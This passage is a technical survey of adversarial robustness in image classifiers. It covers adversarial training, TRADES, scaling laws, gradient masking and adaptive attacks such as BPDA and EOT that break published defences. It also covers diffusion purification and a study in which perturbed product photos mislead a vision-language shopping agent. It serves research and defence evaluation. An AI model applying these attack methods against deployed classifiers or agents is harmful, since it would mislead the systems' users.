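Doubling an image's width and height multiplies $d$ by four and so doubles the number of examples needed. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can reduce this number by more than a factor of $\log d$. But the result depends on the data. If every input value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, rounding the inputs first erases any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough again. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of examples they required. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

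Their experiments with real images fit the theory. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy as the training set grew.

Collecting more data isn't always a simple remedy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) shows that much of the extra data can be unlabeled, because checking whether a perturbation changes a classifier's answer doesn't require knowing the correct one. But *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple models, extra data can at first widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers in error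 on unperturbed inputs.

### High-dimensional geometry and the perceptual manifold

Several theorems from 2018 give a geometric explanation. For certain distributions of data in many dimensions, any boundary between classes must pass close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust. Schmidt and colleagues object that one such bound would also apply to human vision, although people easily recognize images that fool networks. Ilyas and colleagues add that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers.

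In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli shifted attention from the geometry of the data to that of the classifier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as all the inputs that the network confidently assigns to it:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample this set, they drew an image of uniform random noise, followed the gradient that raises the probability of class $c$, clipped the pixels to the valid range, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. They then measured how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio

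$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10.

The manifold of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class had an estimated dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's figure exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a string of gibberish had about as large a manifold as a real description. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many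 images that people would reject. They propose that these manifolds fill so much of image space that every photograph lies close to every wrong class.

Strictly speaking, the set of images above the 0.9 threshold has all 3,072 dimensions in both robust and fragile networks, because a network's output changes continuously and any image above the threshold has a small neighbourhood of images that also pass. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and the samples begin as noise. A million images of untouched uniform noise would score about 3,063 on the same formula, so the figure of 3,060 mainly shows that a standard network will confidently classify noise after very small changes to it. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014, when a digit classifier gave some class a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of pure noise images.

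To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the manifold with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position and derived its expected squared distance from a random point:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dist}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2.$$

Two independent random pixel values differ by a mean square of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point. In the other $d$ directions, the point typically lies $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid's effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ accounts for part of that distance. With $D = 3072$, the total squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

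They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust ones had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and the squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near zero to about 600 as the ratio fell. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Most samples looked like noise even for robust networks, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the narrowest classes were recognizable as deer, dogs and horses.

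### Does the shape of the manifold cause the weakness?

The toy model shows that higher dimension brings the manifold nearer, but neither it nor the correlations establish that higher dimension brings the manifold within an attacker's reach. The ellipsoid, at a squared distance of 50, is close compared with another random point, at 512, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3. The real networks' manifolds did come much closer than the ellipsoid, so the rest of the explanation depends on how networks behave rather than on dimension alone.

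The sampling method should also produce some correlation between distance and dimension. Samples stay noise-like, with a high participation ratio, if the noise has to move only a little before the network accepts it, but they can become more alike if it has to move further, lowering the ratio.

Causation could also run the other way, because the robust networks had all gone through some form of adversarial training, which pushes class boundaries away from photographs and may narrow the manifolds as a side effect. One network had 43.2% robust accuracy even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class. Substantial robustness evidently doesn't require a manifold anywhere near as narrow as the set of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues could still be right that complete robustness does, but none of their 18 networks is robust enough to test this.

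### Robust networks and human categories

A network can also resist small perturbations without classifying images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

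On pictures made to expose a given classifier, its answers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even when all ten people chose the same label. The two classifiers in each pair always disagreed, so their average agreement with people on that pair's pictures had to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people consistently while its rivals failed, but none of them did.

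These pictures were a severe test because the researchers had searched for each classifier's errors. On the same pictures, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, the classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. All 17 were highly ranked models, so the comparison is weak evidence about how fragile and robust networks differ.

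The mismatch probably arises because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and gives no direct guidance elsewhere about where a category should end. This is compatible with the perceptual-manifold study, which also found that robust networks confidently accept many images that people would not. Robustness scores are therefore a poor substitute for asking people.

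### Where the explanations make different predictions

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A fragile feature may consist of thousands of faint pixel contributions, which a nearly linear network adds up. Robust training discards such features, which leaves less usable information in each image. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect robust training to need more images, and Schmidt and colleagues found that it does. Wide manifolds could result when a network relies on fragile features and has never learned to reject noise.

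If overfitting is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, more data and better regularization should make ordinary networks robust. But ordinary training should keep producing vulnerable networks, however much data it uses, if the main cause is useful but fragile features, because those features still predict the label. The relabelling experiments support the fragile-features explanation for perturbations that transfer between networks, while Nakkiran's experiments support the overfitting explanation for some that don't.

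A more direct test of the manifold hypothesis would be to train a network to have narrow manifolds without showing it adversarial examples, then attack it near real photographs. The network should become more robust if width is the cause, but if fragile features are the cause, it could learn to reject noise far from any photograph and remain just as easy to fool. In a small experiment of this kind in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network to reject random noise without error, but one gradient step was still enough to make it accept noise images again.

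## Adversarial training and what it costs

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on one-step adversarial examples in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD in 2017. Nearly all of the most robust image classifiers still use some version of the 2017 method. Its min-max objective has an inner problem, which is to find the most harmful change to each image, and an outer problem, which is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Training a deep network solves both only approximately.

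### One training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10: a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, for example 1,024 of them, and freeze the current weights.
2. Start from a random point within the budget around each image and run ten steps of PGD.
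3. Freeze the perturbed images and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights slightly against the gradient, discard the perturbed images and draw the next batch.

The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because the network soon learns to resist the old ones. Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the perturbation exactly maximizes the loss, but PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

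For the linear classifier described earlier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers a cat's score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.96. Adversarial training therefore computes the loss for every cat as if its score were 0.96 lower. Setting a weight to zero reduces this penalty, so the classifier may do better under attack without an input that improves clean accuracy only a little.

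The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, or single runs of the network. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to compute the output and two to compute the gradient for the weights. Their adversarial step takes about 27, nine times as many, and the ten PGD steps account for 20 of these. On ImageNet, researchers often use less computation for the attack. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, used three PGD steps instead of ten.

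### TRADES: accuracy plus stability

A classifier can fail on a perturbed image because it already got the original wrong, or because it got the original right but a class boundary lies within the attacker's reach. Robust error is the sum of these two kinds of error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) used this split to design a loss called TRADES:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

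The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes any change in the output under attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph of a cat and 0.6 on the perturbed copy, with "dog" as the only alternative. The accuracy term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $\beta = 5$, the total loss is about 1.24, most of it from the divergence term, even though the network classifies both images correctly. The divergence term doesn't involve the label, and it would be useless by itself because a network that gave the same answer to every image would have zero divergence.

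A larger $\beta$ should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but sometimes clean accuracy falls with little or no gain in robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$ and was 70.69% with $\beta = 6$. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work showing that TRADES, with some settings, makes gradients less useful to an attacker, so gradient-based tests overstate robustness.

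### Robust overfitting and generated images

During adversarial training, robust accuracy often keeps rising on the training images but peaks partway through on test images and then falls, a pattern known as robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, a network can usually fit its training set perfectly and still keep improving on new images. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described the pattern and found that simply stopping at the peak matched the gains from many elaborate methods, including TRADES.

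Stopping training early limits the damage, but the network still has too few examples, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. Generating more examples works better. Researchers train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then use it to make millions more. The classifier rarely or never trains on the same image twice, so it can't easily memorize its training set.

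Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the rest of the training the same. With only real images, their network reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. The usual benefit is probably smaller, because they used a vision transformer, which needs a lot of data, and did not stop training early. On RobustBench, the Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss method also did better with generated images, scoring 57.09% without them and 67.73% with 20 million, even though the second entry used a smaller network.

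Images from a diffusion model help the classifier even though that model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs. This is probably because the diffusion model learns how such photographs vary, which the classifier has trouble learning from the originals while it is also under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one classifier entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the previous record.

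### Scaling laws and human accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far larger networks and more generated data could take this approach. In 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network from 6 to 316 million weights, the number of generated images from 5 to 100 million, and the quality of those images. They fitted several formulas to the results, including

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

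where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images and $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while $E$ is a floor that neither can lower. Poorer images change $B$ and raise the floor.

Under the formula, $N$ and $D$ should increase at about the same rate when the images are high quality. The previous record holder used too large a network for its computing budget. With the same budget, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher than the previous record. A larger run with 500 million training samples reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

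The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is roughly what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate people achieve. Even with unlimited perfect data, reaching that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the curve to about a billion times more computation.

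The predicted ceiling on robustness depends partly on the choice of formula. Another formula fitted to the data has no lower limit on the loss, and for one generator it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, below the limit of 0.56 in the formula above. The data therefore can't establish where the ceiling is, or whether current methods have one. It is more certain that each further gain in robustness requires far more computing than the last.

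To check the ceiling in another way, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that neither the three people nor GPT-4 could reliably recognize the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a perturbed horse now looked like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. Perturbations within a budget of 8/255 therefore aren't always imperceptible on 32-by-32-pixel images, and a perfect score may not be desirable.

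The human figure does not measure human robustness in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might have fooled them more often. The participants were also few and knew the purpose of the study. The match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but the two numbers measure different things.

### The best scores and MeanSparse

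RobustBench lists the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues is a large improvement. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the top scores on the list are 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, both from networks modified with MeanSparse.

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a filter to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For each channel of internal features, the filter uses the average value $\mu$ on the training images and a threshold $T$ proportional to the usual spread:

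$$z \mapsto \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |z-\mu| \le T, \\ z & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the average is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, then 2.1 becomes 2.0, but 2.5 stays unchanged. Removing small variations around the average barely lowers clean accuracy and can erase the effects of a perturbation.

The filter has a side effect, though. Its output is flat near the average, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient-based attack gets no indication of which way to push. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can get around this by substituting a smoother function when it computes the gradient. RobustBench reports such attacks on three MeanSparse networks:

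| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the adaptive attack left the modified network with a lower score than the original. MeanSparse therefore seems to have made the networks harder to test without making them more robust. The 62.12% on ImageNet also comes from AutoAttack. If an adaptive attack lowered it as much as it did the CIFAR scores, the true figure would be no higher than about 60%.

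RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The unmodified network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-10, but Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Wu and colleagues published a stronger result in 2025, which is not on the leaderboard. Their large vision transformer reached 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. They used the familiar combination of TRADES and 50 million generated images, but trained for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as their baseline. This is the best CIFAR-10 result here that does not depend on a filter known to obstruct gradients, although it still needs adaptive testing.

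### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust classifiers generally make more mistakes on unaltered images than normally trained ones, but papers seldom report the accuracy of a normally trained network for comparison. Bunzel therefore compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on RobustBench with published results for normally trained classifiers. For 90 of the models, he found a result for the same network design.

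| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to same design | Mean gap to best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 4.0 points (9 models) | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.9 points (41 models) | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.5 points (30 models) | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 14.0 points (10 models) | 29.5 points |

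The gap between a robust model and an ordinarily trained model of the same design is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs or use far more data, so the gap in the last column also reflects those advantages. That column may still matter to someone choosing a classifier, because it shows how much accuracy they would give up by choosing a robust model over the best one available.

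Even comparisons between identical designs are imperfect, because the ordinary results come from different papers with different training methods. Some robust models also had more training data than their ordinary counterparts, which makes the loss in clean accuracy look smaller. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) made a more controlled comparison by training three sizes of the same transformer on ImageNet with and without attacks. It estimated the loss in clean accuracy at about 10 percentage points.

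The loss of clean accuracy has been shrinking. In Bunzel's tables, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rises from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the transformer of Wu and colleagues is more accurate on clean images than RobustBench's ordinary comparison network, which scores 94.78%. Robust training may still have lowered the transformer's accuracy, because an ordinary transformer with the same data and training time might have done better. Methods designed to reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy have had modest effects on larger images. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* raised a network's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 percentage points.

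### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In a version of their example, each input has one strong feature, which equals the label $y = \pm 1$ in 95% of cases, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time.

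An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The averaging classifier then misclassifies almost every input. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can avoid this. The strong and weak features point to different labels in 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases to reach 99% accuracy. But an attacker can create the same conflict in the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct, and the classifier will again follow the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19%. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson,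 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument doesn't require the classifier to be linear.

Photographs may not resemble this example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between images with different labels. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by about 0.21 in the L-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. That gap is wide enough for some classifier to label all of these images correctly and keep each label unchanged under any perturbation within the budget. On this view, accuracy suffers because of how networks learn, not because it conflicts with robustness.

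This shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone could find it from the training images. The human study also suggests that, although actual photographs of horses and birds may be far apart, an attacker can sometimes turn a photograph of a horse into an image that people would call a bird. On those images, a classifier that agrees with people scores worse on the benchmark. That limits how robust a classifier with human-like judgment can be, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unaltered photographs.

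Another possibility is that robust classifiers need to be more complex. Morris and colleagues cite a construction by Nakkiran in which linear classifiers can't be both robust and accurate, from which he concluded that the conflict was between robustness and simplicity. Their own theorem takes this idea to its limit by allowing any classifier at all. It compares the boundary between two classes that gives the best clean accuracy with the boundary that gives the best robust accuracy. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between the two is at most

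$$C\sqrt{\epsilon} \;\text{ if the clean boundary has corners,} \qquad C\epsilon \;\text{ if it is smooth.}$$

As the budget $\epsilon$ shrinks, the robust boundary approaches the most accurate one at a known rate. The exponents in the new bounds don't depend on $d$, the number of input values. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and a budget of 0.031, that factor is 0.999, so the bound barely shrinks.

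The theorem doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because $C$ depends on the data and can be large. In the smooth case, $C$ typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. The version for finite datasets also assumes at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, which is more than $10^{6900}$ for CIFAR-10. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem makes a universal conflict between robustness and accuracy less plausible, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a real network must lose at 8/255.

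### Probabilistic robustness, a weaker goal

Training for a weaker goal, such as probabilistic robustness, can reduce the drawbacks of adversarial training. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier still gives the right answer after a random perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution. It allows some harmful perturbations to exist as long as they are rare. This is much weaker than robustness to an attacker. In the linear classifier example, perturbations with random signs almost never change the answer for the cat, but an attacker with the same perturbation budget can change it every time.

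*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains a network on several adversarial examples drawn for each image, giving less weight to the most harmful ones. An example with loss $\ell$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-c\ell}$. With $c = 1$, two examples with losses of 0.5 and 3 get weights of 0.92 and 0.08, whereas ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally.

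They also prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. It looks complicated, but most of its terms cancel, leaving

$$\text{probabilistic robustness} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{average loss under random noise}}{\text{smallest loss of any wrong answer}}.$$

When a classifier is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.07, at least 90% of random perturbations must therefore be harmless. This bound improves whenever the loss on noisy images falls, so training on images with ordinary random noise has the same goal. Zhang and colleagues report that their method consistently improves probabilistic robustness. That is useful against a noisy sensor, but an attacker who can compute gradients needs only one of the rare perturbations that still cause an error.

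## How defences are tested, and why many have failed

Many published defences scored well only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. They failed when someone designed an attack specifically for them.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking happens when a defence hides the gradient, or makes it useless, without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the linear cat classifier described earlier first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 possible levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives the fast gradient sign method and PGD no direction to move in. But the old perturbation still works, because a shift of 8 steps carries about 8 in every 17 colour values across a rounding boundary. Each of those values jumps by 17 steps, so the score still falls by 0.96 on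 average.

Randomness can also mask a gradient, because a defence that randomly crops or blurs each image gives the attacker a different gradient every time. A classifier's extreme confidence has a similar effect. If the raw score of the correct class is 200 higher than all the others, the computer rounds that class's probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero.

Some test results mean that a gradient-based attack has probably failed for a reason other than the model's robustness. One such result is robust accuracy that rises as the perturbation budget grows, or that stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. Another is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information.

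### How attackers respond

An adaptive attack starts from how the defence works. When the defence contains a step $g$ with no useful gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces $g$ with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is to pretend that $g$ leaves the image unchanged:

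$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

For the rounding classifier, this recovers the original weights, and so the right direction in which to change each pixel. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. This is the same method, expectation over transformation (EOT), that makes printed patterns work from many angles.

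In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for systems that retrieve documents, reports that seven relied on masked gradients and broke under attacks tailored to them. Adversarial training was among the exceptions. Carlini has since written that most of that year's defences "just broke existing attack algorithms". In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen more defences, with the same outcome. They concluded that a tester must act as an attacker who knows the defence and can adapt to it.

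Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, report that later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Researchers choose which defences to attack, so this total doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. The 2018 result is more informative because it covered defences that had all just passed peer review at the same conference.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

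Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the image with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;z.$$

A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues added noise up to a tenth of the way through the model's noise schedule. With a standard schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 pixel levels out of 255, about five times the largest change allowed in an 8/255 attack.

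However, noise alone doesn't outweigh the perturbation. In the linear example, noise of this size typically moves the score by only about 0.09 because most of it cancels, while the perturbation still moves it by about 0.9. The diffusion model therefore has to replace the attacker's pattern with detail typical of real photographs. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and perturbed images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but the bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it doesn't show that purification brings the image closer to the original.

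DiffPure was attractive because it doesn't require retraining the classifier and isn't tied to one type of perturbation. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell to 39.86% even though clean accuracy rose slightly, which in hindsight looks like a warning.

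The weak point was the gradient. An exact attack has to differentiate through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing those results. It is exact in theory but depends on a numerical solver in practice. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead approximated the purifier with fewer denoising steps and differentiated through those directly. *ADBM* (2024) later computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the others. The estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell as the attacks improved:

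| Attack | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Purifier treated as leaving the image unchanged | 81.4% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack | Fewer denoising steps | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | Fewer denoising steps | 46.8% |
| PGD with EOT | Full gradient | 45.8% |

The defence had gone from five points ahead of adversarial training to almost twenty behind. Other purifiers did worse. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of one, GDMP, from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of another, DISCO, from 47.18% to zero.

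BPDA had been the usual test for purifiers, and it made them look more robust than the other tests did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that JPEG compression and blurring barely change an image, so BPDA can get a good approximate gradient by treating them as if they changed nothing. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

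### Randomness and repeated attempts

About 46% is still far better than an undefended network achieves, but some of that may come from randomness rather than from removing the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that purifiers mostly rely on randomness to avoid the attack's direction and have little ability to remove the perturbation.

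A defence that purifies images randomly may fail on one attempt after succeeding on another, so an attacker can gain by trying again. If the classifier gets a perturbed image right after 90% of random purifications, the image will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that one-shot tests understate this risk. They also found that averaging gradients over all random draws can make an attack less effective, because different draws may need different perturbations, so they attack selected draws instead.

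A defender could purify several copies and take a majority vote. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that purification still fails badly once the attacker has correct gradients. They prove that a gradient-based attack effectively targets the diffusion model, making the purifier itself produce images that suit the attacker. They also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceived similarity instead of an Lp norm. In tests reported by *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though *TARO*'s own purifier did much better. This result isn't comparable with the 45.8% in the table, because the attacker's changes were limited in a different way.

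Thorough tests require a lot of computation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows recent practice in using 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws at each, which means computing 4,000 gradients per image, each through the whole purifier. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 GPUs, though it started from only 64 correctly classified images. It left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces the memory needed for exact gradients, and warns that less demanding approximations can make a defence look stronger than it is. Defenders who lack the resources to run the stronger test will therefore tend to publish better results.

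### Purifying what an AI agent sees

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers on the inputs of an AI agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent saw a shop page with five products and had to choose the one it was asked for. To make the agent choose a wrong product, the attacker could alter that product's photograph by up to 64/255, a visible change that still left the product recognizable.

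Lin and colleagues first used attackers who knew the agent's model but not the defence, then attackers who optimized the perturbation through the defence. The share of correct choices on 60 pages was:

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
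| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

DC-4 adds extra noise where the model's attention is concentrated and needs only four runs of the diffusion model. DC-4+ uses more noise in the rest of the image. The 80.8% for DC-4+ is the most encouraging result here, but Lin and colleagues treat the diffusion purifiers' results under adaptive attack as upper bounds. Their attack took 60 steps with two random draws at each, far fewer than the 200 steps and 20 draws now common on CIFAR-10. The test also used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval is wide, from 70.8% to 90.0%.

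Purifiers usually resize an image to the 256 by 256 pixels that their diffusion model expects. The study found that this destroys small text, a problem that tests on small photographs miss. On questions about text in photographs, DC-4 with resizing lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. When the purifier worked on overlapping tiles at full resolution, it fell by 4.0 points.

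### Detectors

A detector rejects a suspicious input instead of trying to classify it correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors. An attacker who knows the detector can include its suspicion score $D$ in the search:

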